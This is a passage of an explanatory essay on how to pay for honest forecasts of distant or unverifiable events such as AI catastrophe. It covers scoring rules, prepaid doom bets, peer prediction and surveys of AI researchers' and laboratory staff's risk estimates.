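The truck drivers learned their mileage within a week and the store managers learned their rank within a quarter, so they could be paid for accuracy soon after making their forecasts. AI laboratory staff may also have to forecast events that are decades away, that would leave them unable to spend the payment, or that nobody could confirm. Ordinary scoring rules and matching bets fail in all three cases, for different reasons.

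### Payments that arrive at different times

The board originally asked about an incident within twelve months, and paid at the end of the year whether or not one happened. Suppose it instead asks about the next ten years and pays the researcher as soon as it knows the answer. She would be paid in year five if an incident happened then, but would have to wait until year ten if none happened.

If she discounts the future at 10% a year, a dollar in year five is worth 1.61 times as much to her as a dollar in year ten. A higher report earns her more in the case where the money comes early and less in the case where it comes late, so she gains by exaggerating. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann work out her best report under the quadratic rule:

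r = (p + e·d) / (1 + e·d)

Here p is her belief, e is the probability that the event happens early, and d is the extra value of an early payment. If she believes there is a 20% chance of an incident and that any incident would come in year five, p and e are both 20%, d is 0.61, and her best report is about 29%. Other strictly proper rules have the same fault, because discounting gives one outcome more weight than the other, as the researcher's shares did.

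Whether she overstates or understates the probability depends on the question. If the board asks whether the firm will go ten years without an incident, only an incident can settle the question early, so she reports 71% instead of the 80% she believes. Other questions can resolve early either way, and it is unclear whether a forecaster would report too high or too low on them. For example, a candidate for chief executive may get the job next month or die before the post falls vacant.

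Questions about timing have the same problem. Suppose an engineer is sure that a technical milestone will come within ten years and thinks every date is equally likely, so she believes there is a 50% chance that it comes in the first five years. If a version of the quadratic rule for whole distributions pays her on the day the milestone arrives, and she discounts future payments at 10% a year, she does best by claiming that the chance is 62%.

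### What forecasters on Metaculus did

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this pattern on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events and earn reputation points under a logarithmic rule. It awards the points soon after each question resolves. Some questions, such as who will win an election, have a fixed date. Others, such as whether a president will dissolve parliament before his term ends, can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end.

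The study used 775 questions with fixed dates and 798 that could resolve early, all settled by August 2024. It compared each of 202 active forecasters' forecasts on one type with the same person's forecasts on the other, and reweighted the questions so that both types covered a similar mix of topics. The table shows the average forecasts implied by the results.

| How often the events happened | Average forecast, fixed date | Average forecast, could happen early |
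|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

The forecasts for events that could happen early were too high, as the theory predicts. But this was a comparison of existing forecasts, and nobody randomly varied when forecasters received their points.

The gap also seems too large for ordinary discounting to explain. Half of the forecasts had a horizon of less than 118 days. Someone who discounts money at 5% a year would value a payment less than 2% more if it came 118 days sooner. That would raise a reported probability of 30% by about a third of a percentage point, but the observed gap was 3.5 points. Metaculus forecasters may be far more impatient for reputation than for money, or they may sincerely expect dramatic events too soon.

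Hoga and Lehmann concede that they can't separate a mental bias of this kind from impatience, but they think impatience is more likely because the error seemed to reverse for 197 questions that could be ruled out early but not confirmed early. Forecasts on those questions tended to be too low. This evidence is limited, because most of the questions were about sports competitions and the pattern was less clear. Some sincere biases would also reverse, since a person who overestimates the chance of a war this year also underestimates the chance of peace.

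### Four ways to deal with delay

The board could increase later payments to make up for the wait. In the ten-year example, it would have to pay 1.61 times as much in year ten as in year five. This works only if the board knows how impatient each person is, and it makes the payments harder to explain.

The board could instead pay everyone on the same date, regardless of when the event happens. Hoga and Lehmann consider this the best option for most purposes, and the board's twelve-month question already works this way. However, delaying payment weakens the incentive. If the researcher discounts at 10% a year, $100 in ten years is worth about $39 to her today, so the $2.25 penalty for reporting 5% instead of 20% shrinks to 87 cents. A fixed payment date also can't delay the reward to her reputation, since colleagues will admire a correct warning on the day it comes true.

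A third option is to offer no reward. That removes the distortion from payment but also any incentive for effort, and the Metaculus results suggest that reputation alone may distort forecasts. Finally, the board could collect the inflated forecasts and correct them afterwards, but it would need to know how much each person had misreported. A correction estimated from four-month forecasts on Metaculus would be a poor guide to ten-year forecasts by laboratory staff.

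### When the event destroys the payment

Impatience makes the researcher exaggerate a risk, but she has the opposite incentive if the event would make her payment worthless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee for the chance that their firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and pays her at the end of the quarter. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the employee cares about her accuracy only if the firm survives, and her best report is zero whatever she believes. Experts who forecast a global catastrophe are in the same position.

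Under the quadratic rule, the only payment that matters to her is the one after survival, 1 − r², which is highest when the probability she reports, r, is zero. Even if the payment keeps a tenth of its value after the event, someone who believes the probability is 20% does best by reporting 2.4%.

A matching bet also fails. A prize paid only after a catastrophe is worth nothing to her, so she prefers a lottery with a 1% chance of winning, and the board concludes that she sees almost no risk. The logarithmic rule's heavy penalty for reporting a probability near zero doesn't help either, because it would apply only after the catastrophe, when losing money would no longer matter to her.

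A firm can partly solve the problem of bankruptcy by depositing the money with a bank or an insurer, which pays the employee whether or not the firm survives. She may then exaggerate the risk, because money is worth more to her after she loses her job, but at least the report that serves her best depends on what she believes. A deposit does not help if a catastrophe ends the use of money.

### Bets paid in advance

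Paying the pessimist first avoids this problem. The economist Bryan Caplan did this in a January 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins automatically if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date (Caplan, 2017).

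Yudkowsky can spend the $100 even if he is right, and Caplan is repaid only if money is still useful. Ignoring interest and default risk, the terms would suit anyone who believes the chance of doom is above 50%, because their expected repayment would be less than $100.

Over 13 years, though, interest matters a lot. At a rate of 2% above inflation, $100 in 2017 is worth about $129 in 2030, so the bet is fair if Caplan has about a 65% chance of getting his $200. If Yudkowsky is certain to pay as long as the world survives, this implies a 35% chance of doom. A risk of default lowers that figure, because part of the 35% is then the chance that the world survives but Yudkowsky doesn't pay. The table shows the probability of doom at which the bet is fair for someone who cares only about the average value of the money. Anyone who thinks doom is more likely than that would rather be in Yudkowsky's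 position, and anyone who thinks it less likely would rather be in Caplan's.

| Interest above inflation | Break-even belief, no default | Break-even belief, 20% chance of default if the world survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 38% |
| 1% | 43% | 29% |
| 2% | 35% | 19% |
| 4% | 17% | none |
| 5.5% | 0% | none |

"None" means the bet is bad for Caplan even if he is certain the world will survive. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

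Yudkowsky's side is even harder to interpret. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage also goes unpaid if the world ends. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation would do better to take that loan, even if he thought doom almost certain. Accepting Caplan's terms is therefore evidence of a person's belief only if he can't borrow more cheaply. Requiring security for repayment doesn't solve the problem, because if Yudkowsky had locked away $200 as a guarantee, he would have had less to spend before 2030 than if he had never bet.

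Yudkowsky also warned readers in the comments that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the probability. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost a bet, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's record to help humanity survive.

Caplan has since made a similar bet with a shorter deadline. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Greg Colburn $250, and that Colburn will owe him $500 plus inflation if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Because the sum doubles in under four years, Colburn is in effect paying interest of at least 19% a year above inflation. At an ordinary rate of 2% above inflation, he would have to put the chance of doom at 46% or more to expect to break even. But a public bet also draws attention to a cause, and a campaigner may value that publicity more than the $250 he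 stands to lose.

A board could use prepayment to measure how likely an employee thinks a catastrophe is. It would offer $100 now in return for a repayment a year later, ask the employee to accept or reject each of a range of repayments, and carry out one of those choices at random. With interest at 2%, an employee who believes that a catastrophe has a 20% chance should agree to repay up to $127.50. One who believes 1% should agree to $103.03, and one who believes 0.1% should agree to $102.10. The last two sums are so close that a small error in estimating the employee's interest rate would hide the difference. Prepaid bets can therefore distinguish a person who expects disaster from one who doesn't, but they are of little use for measuring small risks.

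### Paying people for predicting their colleagues

Some outcomes can never be observed, such as how many incidents a laboratory would have had under a safety policy that it didn't adopt. Others can be observed but take a lot of work to check. Lehmann points out that a scoring rule still works if the organiser checks only some of these. If it takes a month to investigate whether a near-miss was serious, the board can investigate a random tenth of the cases and pay only on those, with a correspondingly larger stake.

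When an outcome cannot be checked, the organiser can compare people's answers with one another. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed this method, called *peer prediction*, in 2005. The organiser asks each person what she has seen, turns her answer into a forecast of what a colleague will say, and pays her for the accuracy of that forecast using a proper scoring rule.

Suppose each employee has read part of the firm's confidential logs and found it either worrying or reassuring. Everyone agrees in advance that the firm has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that 80% of the staff at a dangerous firm would find their logs worrying, compared with 30% at a safe one. An employee with worrying logs should then expect a 50% chance that a colleague's logs are also worrying. If her own logs were reassuring, that chance is 33%. With a $100 stake, the quadratic rule pays her as follows.

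| Her answer | If the colleague answers "worrying" | If the colleague answers "reassuring" |
|---|---|---|
| "Worrying" | $75.00 | $75.00 |
| "Reassuring" | $55.56 | $88.89 |

If everyone else is honest, telling the truth is her best choice. If her logs were worrying, she expects $75.00 for the truth and $72.22 for a lie. If they were reassuring, she expects $77.78 for the truth and $75.00 for a lie.

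If the whole staff always answers "reassuring", however, each employee earns $88.89 every time, more than honest answers earn. Employees who all know what management would like to hear can settle on that answer without discussing it, and anyone who then admits to seeing worrying logs loses $13.89.

In an online experiment that Lehmann describes, Gao and colleagues (2014) had people play a simple peer prediction game repeatedly. The players soon began to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and they reported less truthfully than a group paid a fixed amount. Collusion was easy to learn in the game and honesty took no effort, so the experiment may exaggerate the danger. But colleagues in one firm also deal with each other repeatedly and can talk to each other.

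### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction also requires the organiser to know what everyone believed before they saw the evidence. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, removes that requirement by asking each person for their own answer and for the share of the others they expect to give each answer. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the share of people who gave that answer divided by the geometric average of the shares people predicted for it. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

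The formula favours answers that are more common than people expected. An employee with worrying logs predicts that 50% of the staff will say "worrying", while a colleague with reassuring logs predicts 33%, so she expects her own answer to be more common than the average prediction. The table applies the formula to a large staff with the same probabilities as before.

| | Dangerous firm | Safe firm | Her expected score if her logs were worrying |
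|---|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "worrying" | 80% | 30% | |
| Average prediction of that share | 46% | 38% | |
| Score for "worrying" | 0.55 | −0.23 | 0.08 |
| Score for "reassuring" | −0.97 | 0.14 | −0.31 |

Worrying logs raise her probability that the firm is dangerous from 20% to 40%, so she weights the two columns by 40% and 60%. Her expected score is higher if she reports honestly, and the same is true for a colleague with reassuring logs.

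The truth serum does not stop collusion either. If everyone answers "reassuring" and predicts that everyone else will, each person scores zero. Honest staff also average zero when the two parts of the score carry equal weight, so collusion then pays as well as honesty and carries less risk.

Most experiments on the truth serum have tested only the effect of telling participants that honesty will maximise their score, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". It seems to improve answers, even when people have a reason to lie. In one of Weaver and Prelec's 2013 experiments, participants earned a little money for every name they claimed to recognise, and so claimed to know many names that the researchers had invented. Telling them that honesty would maximise their score removed almost all of this exaggeration. In a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec,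 psychologists who received the same assurance admitted to questionable research practices slightly more often.

These results are encouraging for a board whose staff face pressure to shade their forecasts. But the payment for lying was small in the first study, and the psychologists answered anonymously. The assurance that honesty maximises the score may also be false, since it is true only if the other respondents are honest and the method's assumptions hold. In a study of energy price forecasts, experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have earned high scores, while those who predicted a rise in between would have earned a negative score. An employee who saw such scores would have good reason to stop believing the assurance.

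### Reciprocal scoring and markets that resolve themselves

*Reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is easier to explain. The organiser divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used this method for questions about the distant future.

Lehmann describes a test in which 1,284 people recruited online each made ten forecasts. One group received a fixed payment, another was paid under a proper scoring rule, and the third was paid for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The group predicting superforecasters was significantly more accurate than the fixed-payment group, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than the scoring-rule group. It also spent as much time and consulted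 as many sources as the scoring-rule group.

The method worked here because the participants had good reason to think superforecasters would be close to the truth. The superforecasters' pay depended on real outcomes, so the study did not test two ordinary groups predicting each other. Karger and colleagues did have two teams of experienced forecasters predict each other's estimates of how policies affected COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were similar, but nobody could check whether they were right.

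At the researcher's firm, the engineers might be paid to predict the safety team's median. If she believes 20% but expects the safety team to say 5%, she earns more by concealing her belief and saying 5%, even if her manager never sees the answer. Outside forecasters would be less likely to share the firm's bias, but they haven't read its logs, so she would still earn the most by leaving out her private information if she had to predict their median instead.

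In a *self-resolving market*, people trade one after another, and the market may close at random after any trade. The final price, rather than a real event, determines what each ticket is worth. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) prove that honest trading is approximately the best choice if everyone else trades honestly. Later traders will have additional information, so each trader should move the price towards the value those traders will reach.

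The experiments so far, which used similar but simpler markets, are hard to interpret. In one by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), traders estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and self-resolving markets, which paid on the closing price, were as accurate as ordinary ones. But few participants passed the comprehension test, so many may not have known which kind of market they were in. In an earlier experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market. They did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, which suggests the traders knew too little for any market to work well.

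A shared belief in a firm's safety would distort such a market throughout trading. If the researcher raises the price from 5% to 20%, she loses money whenever her colleagues bring it back down before the close, whereas in an ordinary market she could wait for the event to prove her right.

### Bets that allow people to start from different beliefs

Peer prediction and the truth serum both assume that everyone held the same belief before seeing any evidence. This is clearly false of staff who have argued about AI risk for years. *Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Xu and Baillon, 2019) proposes two bets that work without this assumption.

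In the *top-flop* bet, a person who has just seen a superhero film bets on whether it will get a higher or lower review score than another superhero film chosen at random. If she liked the film, she should bet on "higher". In the *target* bet, she chooses which of the two films will score above a fixed mark. She only needs to regard the films as similar beforehand and to think a better film is more likely to please her. Other people may start from different beliefs and interpret the same evidence differently.

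When there is no outside score to settle bets, the bettors' own choices can settle them. Xu and Baillon give an example with four players. In a version for laboratories, Anna and Ben have read logs from one firm, and Carla and David have read logs from another. Each bets on whether their firm will look more or less worrying than the other. Anna wins with "more" if Ben says "more" and Carla says "less", and she wins with "less" if Ben says "less" and Carla says "more". If Ben and Carla give the same answer, Anna gets nothing.

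This bet has an advantage over peer prediction, because nobody wins if all four agree to say "less". But the staff of one firm can still gain by colluding. With the probabilities used above and independent risks at the two firms, Anna has a 28% chance of winning if everyone is honest. If she and Ben always say "less" while the other firm's staff stay honest, her chance rises to 40%. The bet also reveals only whether her logs were worrying, not her probability of an incident.

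Another method, *peer betting*, weakens the common-belief assumption without removing it. In experiments by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee that Lehmann reviews, participants could do extra tasks to learn which of two boxes was correct. Those who bet on their peers' answers did more of these tasks than people who received a fixed payment, but fewer than people who bet on the truth. In a second study, peer betting led people to admit to 10% more breaches of infection-control guidance. This suggests that such payments can overcome some embarrassment, though participants found the method harder to understand.

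No method of this kind can fully prevent collusion, because the organiser can see only whether respondents agree, not whether they are right. Even without collusion, if a laboratory's staff sincerely believe the probability is 5% because they all trust the same flawed safety test, they will predict one another well and be paid. Recruiting from several employers makes a shared answer less likely, but respondents may still have trained in the same field and read the same papers.

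### Paying for a nearer event instead

The alternative is to pay for forecasts of an event that can be checked soon and that people think is connected with the distant one. Since the board can't pay the researcher for foreseeing a catastrophe, it can pay her for forecasting whether a serious incident will happen this year. Her payment then depends on the incident rather than on her colleagues, so she can profit from being the only person who is right.

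*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet of this type. One side staked $60,000 that US output per person, after inflation, would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The other staked $240,000 against it. The bet is fair at a probability of 20%, ignoring the chance that money will matter less to the winners in a much richer country. Official statistics can settle it, and both sides will probably still have a use for money. But it measures beliefs about growth rather than catastrophe, and a person could expect rapid growth without a catastrophe, or a catastrophe before any rapid growth.

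The link between a near event and a distant one is itself a belief:

chance of catastrophe = chance of incident × chance of catastrophe if there is an incident + chance of no incident × chance of catastrophe if there is none

Suppose the researcher honestly reports a 20% chance of an incident. If she thinks a later catastrophe has a 5% chance after an incident and a 1% chance otherwise, her overall figure for catastrophe is 1.8%. If she instead puts the chance after an incident at 20%, the overall figure is 4.8%. Her paid forecast is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which view she holds. An incident could even reduce the long-term danger by frightening the industry into taking more care.

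*Choice-matching*, a method that Cvitanić and colleagues published in 2019, is meant to use the link without asking people to state it. Lehmann illustrates it with nuclear fusion. Each person chooses a range for the share of the world's energy that fusion will supply in 2100 and forecasts whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. She earns money for her own accuracy on the milestone and for the average accuracy of everyone who chose the same range. If a sceptic pretended to be an optimist, part of her pay would depend on people whose milestone forecasts she thinks are wrong.

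This works only if people who disagree about the distant question also disagree about the near one. Researchers in Warsaw tried to measure how much residents would pay for solar panels by linking it to how much they would give for reforestation. Only 54% of those surveyed thought that people who would pay more for solar panels would also give more for reforestation, and 25% thought the opposite.

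A near event can also help to identify forecasters worth listening to. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) rated forecasters in two past tournaments by combining their accuracy on settled questions with how close their forecasts on open questions were to other forecasters' combined view. The combined rating predicted final accuracy better than accuracy on settled questions alone, mainly early on, when few questions had been settled. But every question in those tournaments eventually resolved, so the result doesn't show that the method works for questions that never do. Someone who forecasts this year's incidents well has shown that she understands how her laboratory fails. She may still not understand how a failure could become a catastrophe, so the board should ask her to estimate the probability of that separately instead of inferring it from her incident forecasts.

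## What AI researchers and laboratory staff say about risk, and how they were asked

AI researchers have given probabilities of catastrophe in surveys, interviews and social media posts, and almost none of them stood to earn anything by being right. Published figures run from well under 1% to above 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who answered and how the question defined catastrophe.

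### Safety specialists and their employers

In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically" worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Forty-four people (38%) replied. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

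Respondents could leave out their employer, and 17 did. The table shows answers to the second question.

| Employer given | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Any employer except MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| None | 45% | 35% |

Career stakes would produce this pattern, since MIRI exists because of the danger and OpenAI sells the technology. But people also choose employers who share their views, and a handful of answers from each organisation is too few to tell the two explanations apart. The survey's author had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five named organisations would put a closely related risk above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 who fitted his description did.

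Some respondents also interpreted the questions differently. One gave 50% but said the answer would be about 15% under a narrow reading of the second question.

A second survey from the same period reached 75 people at a wider set of organisations. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The definition included deliberate misuse, which should have raised the figures, but the format may have lowered them. Respondents picked from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Only one of the respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI.

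Conjecture, an AI safety company, polled its own staff in April 2023. The 23 people who answered gave a median probability of 70% that humans would go extinct, or lose power in a similarly permanent way, because they could not control AI. When the question included misuse, the median was 80%. The company set no time limit, and some staff objected to this. A company founded to prevent a disaster attracts people who expect one, so similar figures from the staff of a large technology company would be much stronger evidence.

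### Surveys of the wider field

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, tries to reach researchers who have no special interest in AI risk. According to its *FAQ*, for its 2023 survey it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It offered payments, typically about $50, so that busy or indifferent people would take part. The payment did not depend on their answers. About 15% responded, or 2,778 people.

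The median probability respondents gave to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report of the results by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, shows that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

The 85% who didn't respond may have been less concerned. At least 55% of respondents gave 5% or more, so the median for all 20,000 would fall below 5% if slightly more than half of the nonrespondents would have given a lower number. AI Impacts can't directly rule out such a small difference between the two groups. Its best evidence against one is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Such people are unlikely to have taken part in order to spread alarm. But the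 same finding weakens the claim that the 5% reflects expertise, because people who could barely remember considering the subject gave it too.

A larger survey, published by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, found less concern. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of researchers said AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% said the reverse. Their most common worry was misinformation. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by members of the survey team, mostly answers no, citing a figure of 3%, although a larger group worried about controlling future systems. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of those invited took part in the survey.

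These results are consistent with the 5% median. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance, expect AI to do more good than harm, and name misinformation when asked what worries her. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

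AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the answers nearly two years later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view in AI Impacts' surveys as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". His wording is stronger than that of the 2023 question, which also counted outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

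The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had written AI papers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after wide news coverage of warnings from laboratory staff. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In the 2023 survey, a similar share gave at least that chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but the wording differed and the Cybernews sample was small, so it is impossible to say whether opinion had changed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems and another 16% wanted a temporary pause. As the biggest danger of the next ten years, 38% chose misuse by people, 28% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20% chose AI systems pursuing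 the wrong goals.

### How much depends on the wording

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and its median estimate was 5%. Another estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and its median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. No respondent contradicted themselves, but randomly assigned groups should not have reversed the order. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

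The same survey contains a larger inconsistency. Respondents gave 2047 as the year by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to outperform humans at every task, but 2116 as the year for automating every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of its questions take the perspective of people who already expect doom, and that some told respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task will be built. His objection applies less to the 5% figure, because AI Impacts found the same median among people who had thought little about the subject whether or not the question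 added conditions.

People may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". In an extreme case, the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was about 2%. When the institute instead showed people examples of rare events and asked for odds of "one in" some number, the median was about one in 30 million. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less easily swayed by how a question is asked, but a round-number median is still a reason for caution.

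Journalists can widen the differences further. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the same study as finding a one-in-five chance of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities" or causing harm that could kill millions. The two figures can't be treated as estimates of the same event, because a system can have a dangerous capability without anybody dying.

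Experts also disagree when they are given the same definition. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that, before 2050, advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%. Others thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

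### What laboratory staff said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", though he hears the same people express fear. In effect, he was accusing them of shading their public reports of risk downwards.

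Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, publicly supported Coxon the same week. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

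Other warnings from that week are harder to turn into probabilities. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board on 9 September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. He also wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This second forecast is conditional. Someone who saw a 20% chance of people building superintelligence without more robust alignment, and a 90% chance of their losing control of it if they did, would put the overall chance of losing control in this way at 18%.

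Public figures also give probabilities for different disasters. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Things can go very badly without everyone dying, so Amodei's higher number doesn't show that he is more worried than Hinton.

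### Four explanations and what each predicts

People drew opposite conclusions from these statements. Axios notes that many readers took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Frightening claims can advertise how powerful a product is. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and thought staff were holding back. Another possibility is that everyone was sincere but only the most worried spoke. The table lists what an observer should see under each explanation.

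| Explanation | Public and private figures | Who gives high figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | About the same | People with and without a stake in AI companies |
| Marketing | Public figures higher | Mainly people who gain from a company's sales or share price |
| Understatement | Private figures higher | Mainly people who are anonymous or have left |
| Selection | About the same for each person | Mainly people who chose safety work, answered a survey or spoke up |

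Marketing alone does not explain the evidence well. Responsible AI UK found the same low level of concern about existential risk in universities and in industry, but if the concern were a sales tactic, it should be more common in industry. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, academics and industry researchers both gave medians of at least 5%. Telling the public that a company has no plan for controlling its future product is also an unlikely way to sell shares. But a company can profit from its staff's sincere fears, for example by giving its most worried researchers a platform, and surveys of researchers would not detect that.

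Coxon's claim of understatement is specific enough to test, but so far it rests mostly on his own account of private conversations. One person who discussed the 2021 survey online noticed a similar, smaller effect in two conversations with people who might have found high probabilities off-putting. This person had unintentionally given them unusually low probabilities of powerful AI arriving soon, which falls somewhere between shading and sincere error. But someone else in the discussion replied that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than the 2021 one, so anonymity had not reliably brought out higher numbers.

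None of these comparisons followed the same people. A better test would be to ask each employee the same question twice, once for publication under her own name and once under credible anonymity. If Coxon is right, the anonymous estimates should be higher, and the gap should be larger for executives than for junior staff.

Selection has the most support. Median answers were 70% at both MIRI and Conjecture, but 5% to 10% among published researchers. Selection also affects which views from laboratories become public. An employee who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1% has little reason to post about it, and someone who thinks it is 50% may never have taken the job. Ten alarming posts from a company with thousands of staff are therefore weak evidence of what its median employee thinks.

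Former staff don't all agree with Coxon, either. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, argues in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence. She says concrete technical dangers, such as AI in nuclear operations, need rigorous evaluation. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks centralised control over AI is the greater danger.

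### Anthropic's polls of its own staff

Anthropic has also used its employees' opinions to decide how dangerous a model is. Its safety policy set a threshold at which a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely, because such a model might speed up AI development beyond what the company could manage. Anthropic relied heavily on automated tests at first, but after its models came to pass most of them, it gave more weight to asking staff who used the models every day.

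Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, its reports on a model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it polled 18 of its heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. None thought the model could completely replace an entry-level researcher.

In February 2026, Anthropic polled 16 people on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become such a replacement within three months, given better tools around it. Anthropic reported that zero out of 16 thought so, but only after further questioning. Five had at first said that the model already qualified or probably would. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had an easier standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

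Asking people what they meant was sensible, but Anthropic questioned only the five whose answers pointed towards the threshold. If two of the other 11 had wrongly answered "no" because they imagined too hard a standard, nobody would have found out. The five also had to defend an answer that could have brought their employer extra safety requirements, and that kind of pressure can make people misreport their views. Anthropic could have avoided biasing the result by having someone outside the company question everybody, or a random selection from both groups.

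In April 2026, one of 18 people polled thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic expected that further questioning would lower these numbers, as it had before, but did not question the respondents further this time.

The samples are too small to settle a close question. Even if the 16 people had been a random sample, a result of zero would have been compatible with up to 17% of all staff believing the opposite. Heavy users know the model best, but they have also chosen to rely on it. Software developers in METR's 2025 study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so daily experience doesn't guarantee an accurate judgement. None of these polls rewarded staff for being right, but Anthropic could have paid them for accurately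 predicting how a model would perform on a specific set of real research tasks three months later.

### Forecasts that were paid

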